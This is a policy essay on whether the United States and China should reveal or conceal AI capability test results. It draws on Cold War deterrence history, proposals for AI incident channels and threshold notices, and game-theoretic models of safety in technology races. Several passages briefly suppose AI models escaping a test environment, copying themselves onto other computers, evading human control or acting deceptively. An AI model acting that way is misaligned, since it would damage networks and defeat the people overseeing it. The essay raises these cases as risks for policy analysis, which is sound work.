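The idea comes from military planning. In *Getting More Deterrence Out of Deliberate Capability Revelation*, a note for the research organisation RAND, Lewis (1989) discussed revealing military capabilities on purpose to strengthen deterrence.

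In 2016 Robert Work, then US Deputy Secretary of Defense, described the Pentagon's approach: "We will reveal for deterrence, and we will conceal for war-fighting advantage."

### When to reveal a secret weapon

Some weapons work only while the enemy doesn't know about them. A cyberattack that relies on a software flaw fails once the enemy repairs the flaw, whereas a new tank still works after the enemy has read about it. The political scientists Green and Long (2020), in *Conceal or Reveal?*, call such a weapon a clandestine capability. It loses much of its military value if the rival finds an effective countermeasure, usually by fixing the weakness it exploits.

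In an earlier essay, *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (2017), Green and Long describe a state's choices when it has such a weapon. If it keeps the weapon secret, the weapon deters nobody. If it announces the weapon without proof, the rival will probably think it is bluffing. If it proves the claim, the rival can start work on a countermeasure. Green and Long argue that revealing the weapon can still benefit the state in a long peacetime competition, although most scholars had concluded that states would nearly always stay silent.

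In their theory, whether a state reveals a capability depends on whether it has other ways to do the same job (uniqueness) and how quickly and effectively it expects its rival to respond. A state is most likely to reveal a capability when it has substitutes and the rival would need years to fix the weakness the capability exploits. It is most likely to conceal one when it has no substitute and the rival could fix the weakness easily. The theory gives no firm answer when only one condition favours revealing, so officials have to weigh the likely loss against the political gain.

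In International Security's 2021 podcast *Concealing and Revealing Clandestine Military Capabilities*, Long explained why revealing a capability is more useful in peacetime than in a crisis or major war. In a major war, a state will simply use the weapon. In a crisis, revealing it may make the rival back down, but the rival can then repair its weaknesses and reopen the dispute two years later. In peacetime, the state has a better chance of turning the rival's caution into a lasting political gain.

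### The Cold War cases

Green and Long's main case is the American effort to track Soviet submarines that carried nuclear missiles. In the 1960s, this tracking gave Washington a rare form of warning that the Soviet Union was preparing for a major war. American officials also thought that the Soviet navy could counter the tracking fairly easily, for instance by making its submarines quieter. Both conditions favoured secrecy, and the United States did not reveal its tracking ability.

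John Walker and other spies in the US Navy revealed to the Soviet Union that the United States could track its submarines. The Soviet Union then built longer-range missiles and kept its submarines closer to home, where its own forces could protect them. The United States needed years to recover some of its ability to track them. By the 1980s, American officials had become confident that Soviet industry would struggle to build truly quiet submarines, whatever it learned about the tracking. Admirals began to discuss the tracking much more openly, including before Congress. A former policymaker told Green and Long that the aim was to show Moscow a mountain of American military and industrial power that was too high to climb.

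Long thinks this worked fairly well. The former policymaker's account is good evidence of what Washington intended but much weaker evidence of how Soviet leaders reacted. Holmes (2020), reviewing the article in *Article Review 145*, also connects the Soviet retreat towards home waters with longer-range missiles and an old Soviet preference for defence, so American tracking was only one reason for the change.

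Green and Long add two shorter cases. According to East German intelligence sources, the United States developed a programme called CANOPY WING in the early 1980s to disrupt Soviet military communications, including those that controlled nuclear forces. The Soviet Union could probably have fixed the weaknesses easily, so the United States had good reason to keep the programme secret. In 1983, the Reagan administration released intercepted Soviet radio messages to show that Moscow was lying about how its air defences had shot down a Korean airliner. The United States had less reason for secrecy in this case because it had other ways to gather intelligence and the Soviet air defence forces were likely to resist an expensive overhaul of their communications.

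A state can sometimes show its lead and still protect it by revealing what a weapon does while hiding how it works. The United States apparently did this in the 1980s with stealth aircraft, which are hard to detect on radar. It let the Soviet Union learn that stealth was real but fed it misleading technical details. In 1988 the CIA reported no evidence of a Soviet system to counter stealth.

### Making the rival waste money

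A leader may prefer that its rival waste money rather than give up. *Selective Disclosure* (Mahnken 2020) recommends that the United States sometimes reveal weapons to provoke an expensive and unproductive response. Before doing so, officials should consider how much the rival cares about the weapon, how its bureaucracy would react, how quickly and easily it could counter the weapon, and how soon the United States could make its next move.

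Mahnken's clearest example of waste is the Soviet response to American plans for fast, high-flying aircraft. The Soviet Union developed the MiG-25 interceptor and the SA-5 anti-aircraft missile at great expense, but the United States never deployed most of the aircraft they were meant to stop. It relied instead on low-flying bombers, which the new Soviet weapons were poorly suited to shooting down.

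The United States also tried to produce this effect by deception. In 1983 and 1984, it ran four tests of an interceptor meant to hit an incoming missile. The test directors planned to blow up the target if the interceptor came close, so that a miss would look like a hit, but the first three interceptors missed by too much. For the fourth test, they removed the explosives and illuminated the target to make it easier for the interceptor's sensors to find. Officials announced a success. The Pentagon later ended the deception, partly because Soviet discovery of it would have damaged the belief in American technical superiority that the programme was meant to encourage.

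Stealth aircraft show that making a rival spend more is different from making it give up. After the United States deployed its F-117 stealth aircraft, the Soviet air defence budget grew by 8 per cent a year, according to Mahnken. If the aim was to make Moscow spend, that may have been a success, but Moscow had not given up. The aircraft entered service in 1983 and the Pentagon did not unveil it until 1988, so the unveiling alone can't explain the increase.

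This strategy is riskier in AI. Soviet anti-aircraft missiles could not attack American cities, so the United States could welcome much of the spending on them. If China responded to an American test result by buying chips and building data centres, it could use them for almost any kind of AI. An attempt to make China waste money might therefore speed up its AI progress.

### Revealing a weapon during a crisis

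*Competition in the Shadow of Technology*, a 2024 study by Jensen, Atalan and Mutlu from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, examines when a state should reveal a disruptive weapon during a crisis. It presents three reasons to reveal, drawn from a formal model in which an aggressor and a defender bargain without fully knowing each other's strength.

A much stronger state can reveal a weapon instead of applying direct military pressure, if the rival notices and revises its estimate of the military balance. Between states of similar strength, a defender can reveal a weapon to make a reckless aggressor reconsider. Jensen and colleagues think this is most useful when the aggressor has become willing to gamble because it believes it is losing. A state can also reveal a weapon to compensate for apparent weakness, for instance after performing poorly in another war. Jensen and colleagues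 expect Russia to show off new weapons in this way after its setbacks in Ukraine.

The study is theoretical and doesn't test its claims against past crises. It argues that the historical record is too uneven to rely on, because states conceal or exaggerate their power. It also praises formal models for making assumptions easy to check, yet it describes its own model in words, without equations. The three reasons cover strong, equal and apparently weak states, so almost any government in a crisis could find one that seemed to fit. The model also treats the rivalry as zero-sum, with one side's gain being the other's loss. It therefore leaves out the shared interest in avoiding accidents that leads governments to consider AI evaluations.

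Jensen and colleagues are more optimistic about revealing weapons in a crisis than Green and Long, who doubt that the gains would last. The two views are compatible if a government only needs time to negotiate. But Jensen and colleagues warn that disclosure could cause escalation or give the rival time to find a countermeasure.

### Proving a cyber capability

Suppose an American laboratory has an unreleased model that can break into well-defended networks without human help, and the US government decides to prove this to Chinese leaders. Those leaders might become more cautious in a dispute if they expected to lose important networks. They might also move money from attacking American systems to defending their own, or accept limits on AI that they would have refused if they thought the two countries were equally capable.

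How much the United States loses by showing its lead depends partly on the proof it offers. Breaking into a Chinese government network would be very convincing, but it could show Chinese engineers which flaw the model had used, and they might repair it within days. If the United States had no other way into that network, then under Green and Long's theory, keeping the flaw secret would be the better choice.

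A shared evaluation could avoid this loss by having the model attack a practice network, so Chinese officials would see what the model could do without learning about any flaw in their own systems. Holmes recommends this kind of partial disclosure for weapons. China also couldn't counter a model's general skill at finding flaws with a single software update, so in this respect the skill is more like the American advantage over noisy submarines than like one cyberattack.

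But success on a practice network is weaker proof. ClearanceJobs' *Hacking for Changing* (2013) described a paper on how "advertising" cyber capabilities could make a target reassess its position and lose confidence in its own systems. According to the article, however, a cyber capability depends on the particular target, and getting into a system is not the same as making it fail. Chinese officials could reasonably doubt that the model would do as well against their own networks.

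China could also copy the capability, and even a bare score could help it do so by proving that the capability was achievable. Green and Long's two conditions mainly concern a rival that fixes its own weakness, rather than one that copies the leader's strength. Green and Long discussed the spread of technology with two critics in Allison, Herzog and colleagues (2020), *Clandestine Capabilities and Technological Diffusion Risks*.

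In *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) want developers to help resolve the main uncertainties, including how long an AI advantage lasts. If the advantage lasted six months, Washington would have to win a concession in that time that would hold after China caught up. Otherwise Beijing could wait until it had closed the gap and then reopen the question.

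### Hiding progress or exaggerating it

A trailing state also has reasons to manage what it reveals. Mahnken writes that China's armed forces long hid new weapons to avoid provoking a concerted response, but later began to display more of them in parades. A Chinese AI laboratory that had almost caught up might likewise stay quiet about its progress to avoid provoking Washington into restricting chip sales further.

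Exaggeration makes more sense for a state that expects its rival to exploit its weakness. In 1955, two years before Khrushchev boasted about his missiles, the Soviet air force flew its few M-4 bombers at an air show in a way that made the fleet look much larger. Holmes gives a less deliberate example from the strategist Edward Luttwak. Soviet warships looked formidable because they carried their missiles and guns on deck, while American ships had better weapons hidden inside their hulls.

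An AI developer could make its model look stronger by giving it far more computing power during a test, and the leader could do this to make its lead look larger. Pruet and colleagues note that many tasks a model can't do with little reasoning become possible with enough computing. A high score might therefore depend on an amount of computing that is too expensive for ordinary use.

Mahnken suggests that the United States might hint at breakthroughs that don't exist or display projects it knows to be dead ends. Chinese officials who knew of this advice would have another good reason to distrust American test results, even honest ones. A government that wants to reassure a rival with evaluations later would be unwise to bluff with them now.

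### What discouragement requires

A lead can discourage a rival only if it looks too large to close. Chapman (2025), in *Are New Defense Companies Giving Away Sensitive Info Through Marketing?*, argues that for much of the past 30 years the United States could deter others by showing its strength, because it was plainly the strongest. That is harder now that a peer rival matches or surpasses the United States in some important areas. An AI test could even encourage such a rival. If a test showed that China was nine months behind, Chinese leaders would know that American laboratories were at the same point only nine months earlier.

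The rival must also be able to tolerate losing. The Soviet Union could have stopped trying to build quieter submarines and still had nuclear missiles on land. Similarly, a government could accept second place in AI if it expected AI to be one source of power among many. Pruet and colleagues cite two essays, *Situational Awareness* and *AI 2027*, that consider how even a small early lead in AI could become decisive. A government that believed this would have strong reasons to keep racing or to attack the leader's programme.

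It is hard to make a lead look permanent while also making losing look survivable. A result impressive enough to do the first could also convince the rival that losing would be a disaster. Showing a lead is more likely to discourage the rival when it concerns a narrow capability in which the rival could survive being behind, especially if the leader offers something in return for restraint.

Late Soviet history gives some support to the strategy. Mahnken cites memoirs and recollections showing that Soviet leaders took President Reagan's missile defence plans seriously. They were particularly reluctant to enter an expensive competition because they knew their economy was in trouble. Their reluctance therefore came partly from an existing economic weakness, which an American demonstration could only expose. A Chinese government that could still pay for chips and data centres would have less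 reason to stop competing.

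## The case for sharing methods and warnings but not results

Supporters of a middle position want rival states to help each other test AI models well and to share what has gone wrong, while each keeps its own models' scores secret. Officials in Washington, for example, might fear that a Chinese model will escape from a badly run test and damage networks in both countries. They could reduce that danger by showing Chinese testers how to build a more secure test environment, and they could warn Beijing promptly if an American model escaped. Neither step requires them to disclose how capable the best American model is.

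Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, proposes "AI safety in parallel". He thinks binding agreements are probably out of reach for now, so each country should make its own systems safer out of self-interest and tell the other some of what works. He most wants them to share ways of testing for dangerous new abilities, such as discovering new pathogens or evading human control. He admits that working out how to test for an ability can be very similar to working out how to build it. But if a technique made a model "25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable", he would probably want even an adversary to have it.

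Sheehan also hopes that talks will reduce worst-case thinking about safety. Leaders who know nothing about a rival's precautions will assume that it takes none. Chinese officials can't prove in a meeting that they test for a particular risk, but American specialists can often tell whether the officials have thought about it seriously. Talks might therefore ease the fear that a rival is reckless, though not the fear that it is far ahead.

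*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) also proposes a modest exchange of technical best practices, while excluding export controls and access to American models from negotiation. Bessent's November speech showed that US policy is already close to this. In September, Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times.

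### Which methods are safe to share

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) identifies four risks of working with a rival on AI safety. Cooperation could make AI more capable everywhere, or help the rival more than one's own side. It could expose secrets about another strategic technology, for instance if a study of AI hacking needed details of a country's digital infrastructure. It could also let a hostile partner do harm, such as by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

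They then judge four areas of research against these risks. They find verification and shared protocols less challenging than shared infrastructure and evaluations, but do not advise against working on the last two. Verification means confirming a claim about an AI system, such as how much computing power its developer used to train it. It is often fairly safe because the state has already chosen to make the claim, whereas an evaluation may uncover something new. Protocols, such as a common definition of an AI incident, mostly record what both sides already know.

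Evaluations are riskier partly because of elicitation, the techniques testers use to see the most a model can do. Telling a language model to "think step by step", for example, improves its performance on many tasks, and a rival that receives a better technique of this kind can use it on its own models. A numerical test of a dangerous ability could also guide someone trying to build that ability, by showing which attempts come closer. Joint testing may require each side to give the other privileged access to its models. However, Bucknall and colleagues see little danger in working together on tests for false or biased output, or on general software for running tests.

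One precedent dates from the early 1960s, when the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonations. The early devices were simple enough for American officials to explain without revealing sensitive information about the weapons. An AI test can be harder to separate from the model it tests than these devices were from the weapons.

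The four risks that Bucknall and colleagues consider cover what a rival could take from cooperation and use, but not how it might react to learning the size of the capability gap. Their paper is therefore a good guide to which methods to share, but it doesn't settle whether to share scores.

### Publishing alignment methods

The essay *Private Capabilities, Public Alignment* proposes that states publish their alignment methods, techniques for making AI systems do what people intend, while keeping their capabilities private. Suppose American researchers find a better way to detect when a model is deceptive. The essay argues that the method would not help China train a bigger model, so the United States could publish it and keep its lead. Chinese developers would become less likely to lose control of their systems, which would make Americans safer too.

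Some methods improve both safety and capability, so sharing them can also help a rival's capabilities. Training a model on human ratings of its answers, for example, usually makes it both safer and more useful. The essay accepts this objection and suggests removing the details that would help a rival's capabilities, or accepting a small loss where that is impossible. That seems reasonable, but it contradicts the essay's claim that publication has no strategic downside.

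The proposal also includes publishing the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. These results may not help a rival improve its models, but like other detailed safety findings, they can show how capable the tested model is. A government that wanted to hide the capability gap would have to keep many of these results private.

### What each form of disclosure reveals

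Governments have several options between sharing test methods and sharing every score. The table compares what a rival could infer from each, assuming the sender is honest and the rival knows its own results.

| Form of disclosure | What a rival could infer about the gap | Safety benefit that remains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Common test methods | Very little, though the hardest tasks hint at what the sender expects its models to attempt soon | Each side can find dangers in its own models |
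| Incident notices | The sender's models can do at least what the notice describes | The rival can look for the same failure and is less likely to mistake an accident for an attack |
| A yes-or-no answer on a danger threshold | Who is ahead, if only one side has crossed the threshold | The rival learns that a dangerous ability exists and can prepare for it |
| Coarse bands, such as low, medium and high danger | Roughly who is ahead, if the two sides are in different bands | Each side can match its precautions to the level of danger |
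| Delayed results | The gap at an earlier date, and a guess at the present one | Both sides can study which tests gave good warning, but too late to prepare for the newest models |
| Results held by a third party | Nothing, unless the third party leaks them or raises an alarm | Someone outside both governments can check models against agreed limits |
| Full scores | The gap on every task in the test | Each side can check the other's judgement about which models are safe |

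### A notice that a model has crossed a threshold

Suppose the American and Chinese governments agree on a cyber threshold, which a model crosses when it breaks into a difficult practice network in at least five runs out of ten. In March, American officials tell Chinese officials that an American model has crossed it. This safety warning is useful because Chinese officials can then tell hospitals and power companies to repair their systems before anyone releases or steals the model.

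AI companies have made similar promises to their own governments. Anthropic pledged to notify a relevant US government body if one of its models needed stronger protection than ASL-2, the company's standard for less dangerous models, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025). The government would then learn that the model was dangerous enough to need better safeguards, without seeing its scores.

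But the notice to Beijing also reveals something about the race. If the best Chinese model succeeds in only two runs out of ten, Chinese officials know that they are behind. They don't know how far, because the American model may have succeeded five times or ten. When a Chinese model crosses the threshold in November and Beijing sends its own notice, both governments can see, without having exchanged scores, that China reached this level eight months after the United States.

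If the agreement makes these notices compulsory, not receiving one is also informative. Every month from March to October, Washington would know that no Chinese model had crossed the threshold. Voluntary notices would reveal less, since a government might not report a model that had crossed it, but they would also give weaker protection.

The governments could choose an easier threshold that both sides had already crossed. A "yes" from each would then reveal little about who was ahead, but it would also provide no warning of a new danger.

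### How warnings reveal capability

Critics of the middle position can say that sharing warnings usually means revealing something about capabilities too. A useful incident notice has to describe what the model did so that others can look for the same behaviour, and that description is also evidence of what the model can do.

Talks after an incident could reveal more about a model's capabilities than the notice does. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren want the two countries to agree on definitions and notification procedures, consult each other, and review incidents afterwards. A review would be good for safety, but investigators looking for the cause would have to ask how capable the model was.

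Precautions can reveal capability as well. Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh write in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* that Anthropic's limited release of its model Mythos appears to have changed the Trump administration's approach to the risks of advanced AI. Chinese specialists were very concerned about the model too. The choice of a test can also reveal capability. If Washington suddenly proposed a joint test for models that copy themselves onto other computers, Beijing might wonder whether an American model had just done so.

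Competing companies already share some of this information. In March 2025, members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, agreed to tell each other about vulnerabilities, threats and "capabilities of concern", such as a model's ability to help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. The agreement allows them to use what they learn only for safety and security. According to the Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), the first year led to concrete improvements at member companies, though the Forum is judging its own programme. The Forum also warns that such sharing quickly loses its value if participants fear it will put them at a competitive disadvantage.

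The companies' experience shows that rivals can exchange warnings, but the six in the pilot (Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) are all American or American-owned. States would find it much harder to enforce limits on how warnings are used. Even if Chinese officials used an American warning only to protect their networks, they would still know what it implied about the race.

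### Warning without ranking

Supporters can reply that governments could make their warnings less precise or delay some of them. If an American AI agent is attacking a Chinese hospital, the hospital's engineers need to know how it gets in and how to block it, but not which company built the model or how well it does on other tests.

Elmgren and Koh propose a channel for sharing factual, technical information about accidents, thefts and misuse by non-state actors. Accusations against the other government would go through other channels. Participation would be voluntary, and the design should give neither side an advantage. They define an incident as something that endangers life or property and needs an urgent, large-scale response. This definition would exclude near misses and, with them, much of the evidence about everyday capabilities.

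Leaving out near misses has a drawback, because they can expose a weakness before it causes serious harm. The Frontier Model Forum suggests sharing them voluntarily instead of through formal reports. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) treats the anonymity of reporters as a design choice. Two governments can't be anonymous to each other, but they could leave out the names of the company and the model, or combine several near misses into one general lesson.

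Another option is to share only coarse bands. *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, by Lee and Hedlin, describes a scheme from the Chinese developer Z.ai and Concordia that sorts models into three zones. Developers can safely publish green models in full, yellow models need a staged release or restricted access, and red models stay unreleased until someone has reviewed them. The scheme is for release decisions, but two governments could also use the colours to warn each other. If both had red models, neither would learn who was ahead. The first red model would still reveal something, much like a threshold notice, though a rival might not know whether the developer had held it back because of its abilities or its weak safeguards.

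Delayed reporting can also obscure the size of the gap. Suppose the two governments in the earlier example report threshold crossings only on 1 January and 1 July. Washington would report its March crossing in July, and Beijing would report its November crossing the following January. An outsider could conclude from the two reports only that the gap was between zero and twelve months. But Beijing would have waited about four months for the American warning, which would have been too late if the developer had released the model in May.

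Delayed reports are better for sharing lessons than for handling emergencies. An urgent warning can't be delayed, and it will often reveal some capability. Elmgren and Koh want a dedicated channel partly because calls on the existing military telephone link between the two countries require 48 hours' notice.

The recipient may still care more about the danger than about the ranking. Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre at a Beijing university, treated the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident as a reason for sustained communication between the two countries. That is one institute's public view, and Chinese officials may have privately drawn other conclusions.

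The reply works well for test methods, general lessons and accidents that either side's models could have caused. It works least well when one side is the first to build a model with a new and dangerous ability. That is when the rival most needs a warning, but almost any useful warning would also reveal that the rival is behind.

### What governments do not yet receive

An incident channel depends on what companies tell their own governments. Lee and Hedlin pointed out in October 2026 that the leading AI companies in both countries do not yet provide the information needed. No US federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government. Some states have passed incident-reporting laws, but federal bills have stalled in Congress. The White House accord with the AI companies commits them to finding and fixing safety problems, but it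 sets no deadline and does not require them to tell regulators.

The US government also has limited means to find out for itself. Its main AI testing centre has an annual budget of $15 million, compared with almost $90 million for Britain's AI Security Institute. American developers released 59 notable models in 2025, while British developers released one.

The Chinese government has more authority over its companies, and its internet regulator has recently required safety tests and protection against loss of control. But China has no specialised central body for AI safety. Several ministries and agencies share the work, and some lack the technical skill to judge an advanced model. Many people with that skill work at private research institutes, which cannot demand access to a company's best models or inspect its internal records.

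Neither government has publicly explained who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). If companies underreported incidents to their own governments, the channel would reveal less about the race but would also be less useful for safety. If Beijing heard nothing from Washington for six months, it could not tell whether American models had behaved well or American companies had not reported incidents to their government.

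## What formal models of technology races say about knowing the gap

The four positions disagree about what governments will do once they know the capability gap. Game theorists study such questions by writing down what each side wants and can do, then looking for an equilibrium, a pair of choices where neither side would gain by changing only its own. An equilibrium shows which assumptions someone has to accept to believe that disclosure is dangerous or safe, but it does not predict what Washington or Beijing will do.

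### A race between two teams

In the model where Armstrong and colleagues found ignorance to be safest, each team has a capability c, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and μ. Each team then chooses its safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the higher score, c − s, builds the AI, which works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

For example, a team with capability 1.2 and safety 0.5 scores 0.7 and beats a fully cautious rival with capability 1.6, which scores 0.6. The winning team's AI then has a 50 per cent chance of causing a disaster.

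A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's AI works, and 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster, where e is the enmity between the teams. When e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when e is 1, it thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

The number μ sets how much capability matters compared with skipping precautions. Skipping every precaution adds one point to a team's score. If μ is 10, the two teams' capabilities usually differ by more than one point, so skipping precautions rarely changes who wins. If μ is 0.5, a team that skips every precaution can always overtake a fully cautious one.

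### Why a small gap is dangerous when both sides know it

Suppose both teams know both capabilities, which differ by Δ. The leader has to decide how safe it can be and still win the race.

If the leader chooses safety s and the trailing team lets it win, the trailing team's expected payoff is (1 − e) × s. To overtake, the trailing team must make up the whole gap Δ by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, which would then be its expected payoff. It therefore does better by overtaking if s − Δ > (1 − e) × s, or equivalently, if s > Δ/e.

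The leader can therefore raise its safety to Δ/e, where Δ is the gap, without prompting the trailing team to overtake. It has no reason to choose less safety, which would only make a disaster more likely. If the gap is at least e, the leader can be completely safe.

With an enmity of 0.5 and a gap of 0.3, the leader's safety is 0.6. The trailing team expects a payoff of 0.3 if it lets the leader win and slightly less than 0.3 if it overtakes, so it stays behind. If the gap shrinks to 0.1, the leader's safety falls to 0.2 and the risk of disaster is 80 per cent. The trailing team never wins in this model, but the leader gives up safety to avoid being overtaken.

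### What teams do when they know less

A team that knows only its own capability c can't adjust its safety level s to the gap. If it reduces its safety slightly, it is worse off whenever it would have won anyway, which happens more often for a more capable team. But it also sometimes beats a rival that would otherwise have finished just ahead, which is worth e × s. The gain and the loss balance when s = c/(1 + e), or at complete safety if that figure is above 1, so less capable teams take more risks.

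If the teams don't know even their own capabilities, neither can tell whether it is weak or how close its rival is. Each expects to win half the time, and both choose the same safety level, μ/(2e), again up to a maximum of 1.

The overall risk is the winner's chance of causing a disaster, averaged over all the capabilities the two teams might have. The table gives this risk for three pairs of values, calculated from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas.

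| Enmity (e) | Highest possible capability (μ) | Unknown capability | Private information | Public information |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.23 |

Going from private to public information raises the risk from 0.33 to 0.42 when enmity is 1 and μ is 2, but lowers it from 0.56 to 0.42 when enmity is 0.5 and μ is 1.

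The public risk is the same in both cases because it depends only on the ratio of e to μ, which is one half in each. For two teams it is r − r²/3, where r is that ratio, provided that μ is at least as large as e. The difference between the two cases therefore comes entirely from what teams do when they know only their own capability. The more capable of two random teams has, on average, two thirds of the highest possible capability. In the high-enmity case that is 1.33, so average safety is 1.33/2, or 0.67. In the low-enmity case it is 0.67, so average safety is 0.67/1.5, or 0.44.

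### Two kinds of dangerous race

Let μ be the importance of skill relative to corner-cutting. Under private information, a reckless team is a weak one, and it can win only if its rival is also weak, so the risk falls in proportion to 1/μ² when μ is large. Under public information, the risk arises whenever the teams are close in skill, whether they are weak or strong, and it falls only in proportion to 1/μ. Secrecy is therefore safer when skill matters much more than corner-cutting.

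When cutting corners on safety can make up for most differences in capability, a team that knows only its own capability can never be sure its lead is secure. With an enmity of 0.5 and μ at 1, even the most capable team possible chooses a safety level of only 0.67, because its rival might be right behind it. If capabilities are public, a team that is clearly ahead knows that its rival is not close.

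With those same values, a team with a capability of 0.9 has a safety level of 0.6 under private information, whatever its rival's capability, so the risk is 40 per cent. The risk falls to zero if the team learns that its rival's capability is 0.3, and rises to 80 per cent if it learns that its rival's capability is 0.8. Whether disclosure raises or lowers risk on average depends on how often each kind of result occurs and how careful the teams were beforehand.

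Lower enmity doesn't guarantee that disclosure helps. In the table's last row, enmity is still 0.5 but μ is 2, and public information is again more dangerous. At this enmity, public and private information are equally risky when μ is about 1.67. For enmities up to about 0.62, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas imply that disclosure raises the risk when μ is greater than [(e + 1)² + e²]/(3e).

Emery-Xu and colleagues print the same threshold with a cube instead of a square, which looks like a misprint. At an enmity of 1, the cube would make disclosure harmful only when μ is above 3, but the table shows that it is already harmful when μ is 2.

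These averages assume that a team initially knows only the range of values its rival's capability could take. American and Chinese officials know more, since they can test each other's released models. So exchanging results would probably change their behaviour less, in either direction, than moving from private to public information does in the model.

This version of the model also has only two teams, while several American and Chinese companies are competing. With five teams, an enmity of 1 and a μ of 2, the risk is 0.60 when capability is unknown and about 0.67 under both private and public information. Competition is then so dangerous that disclosure hardly changes the risk.

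### When luck can decide the race

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the team with the higher score always wins, however small the difference. Real research involves more luck. In an Effective Altruism Forum summary of their paper, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager give the example of graphite, which can slow neutrons in a nuclear reactor. Soviet scientists had discovered this before Enrico Fermi used it in the United States, but they failed to apply it to their own programme.

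Emery-Xu and colleagues keep most of the earlier model and add decisiveness, m, which measures how reliably the state with the higher score wins. If a state's score is ahead by d, its probability of winning is 1/(1 + exp(−m × d)). When m is 0, each state has an even chance of winning, whatever the scores. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52 per cent chance of winning when m is 1, 65 per cent when m is 6, and 88 per cent when m is 20. As m grows without limit, the leader becomes certain to win and the results match those of Armstrong and colleagues.

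Decisiveness matters most when the two states are close. For two states that know they are equal, Emery-Xu and colleagues' payoffs imply a safety level of 2/(m × e), capped at 1, where m is decisiveness and e is enmity. With an enmity of 0.9, safety is 0.11 when m is 20, 0.37 when m is 6, and 0.74 when m is 3. In Armstrong and colleagues' version, it would be zero. A little luck in who wins makes the race much safer, because a state that cuts corners then accepts the full extra risk of disaster for only a small improvement in its chances of winning.

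Luck makes less difference under private information, because a weak state still doesn't know whether it is hopelessly behind or nearly level, so it keeps taking risks. As m falls, risk therefore drops faster under public information than under private information. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' main example, where μ is 1.44 and enmity (η) is 0.9, public information is safer when m is below about 6, and private information is safer above that.

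Even above 6, disclosure may do little harm in this example. As m grows without limit, the extra danger almost vanishes, and the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give a risk of about 0.495 under both private and public information. A higher μ would leave a larger difference.

The atomic bomb shows how decisiveness can change during a race. In 1939 and 1940, scientists' estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed enough for the United States to forecast fairly accurately when it would have a bomb. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that American officials then saw the race as much more decisive and spent more on speed relative to safety. But fear of Germany was also growing over those years, so greater certainty can't explain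 all of the change.

In the basic version of both models, only the winner can cause a disaster, though an AI system built by the trailing state might cause one too. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's precautions also affect the risk, the risk rises whether information is unknown, private or public, because each state gets less of the benefit of its own caution and so takes less care.

### Four historical races

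Emery-Xu and colleagues compare their results with four cases, which they classify by whether information was private or public, how far the trailing state was behind a capable leader, and how much risk the trailing state took.

| Information | Small gap | Large gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Private | South African nuclear weapons programme: low risk | Race for intercontinental missiles: high risk |
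| Public | Space race: high risk | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty: low risk |

The pattern fits the theory, but the classification of the cases is open to doubt. In the missile race, the United States was supposedly the trailing state but was actually ahead. The main sign of danger is the American build-up, an acceleration that continued after the false belief that the country was behind had been corrected.

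The space race has a similar problem, because the American response to Sputnik was also mostly to accelerate. In a note, Emery-Xu and colleagues accept that the space race was probably less risky overall than many other technology races. They mention the Challenger disaster as an example of its dangers, but that was in 1986, almost three decades after Sputnik.

South Africa worked on nuclear weapons in secret from 1971, assembled its first in 1979 and had six by 1990. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that this secrecy helped to prevent a regional race. It may well have, but the hidden gap would then seem to have been large. South Africa was far behind the United States and the Soviet Union, and Emery-Xu and colleagues themselves say that its rivals did not know how far behind South Africa they were.

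The Non-Proliferation Treaty is an agreement among many states, not a race between two. Most of its members gave up nuclear weapons in return for help with civilian nuclear technology, and they risked strong international retaliation if they broke their promise. Either the help or the risk of retaliation could explain why countries such as Argentina and Brazil held back, even if the size of the gap had nothing to do with it.

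The four cases illustrate the theory but do little to test it, because there is only one case for each combination and no independent measure of how much safety any of these states gave up.

### When a larger gap is more dangerous

In the models described so far, states that know they are far apart have less reason to race. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) shows that this may not hold if a trailing state can deploy a technology while the leader is still making its own version safe.

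In one model of a technology race, two states gradually learn about a technology, and each can see how much the other knows. There are three levels of knowledge, and a state that reaches the third can use the technology with no risk of disaster. Before then, it can either wait or deploy what it has and hope to win. The most powerful version a state can build is also the one it understands least. In one example, deploying that version carries an 11 per cent risk of disaster, compared with 1 per cent for a version one step less powerful.

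A state on the first level that wants to compete immediately must accept the 11 per cent risk. If it catches up to a leader on the second level, it can deploy something equally powerful at a 1 per cent risk. Catching up therefore makes the race safer if the state is desperate enough to deploy while behind.

This happens when enmity is high and the trailing state's weaker technology still has a reasonable chance of success. If enmity is moderate, or the weaker technology would almost certainly fail, the trailing state waits and becomes dangerous only after it has caught up, when both states have something worth deploying. If enmity is low enough, neither state takes a risk at any stage.

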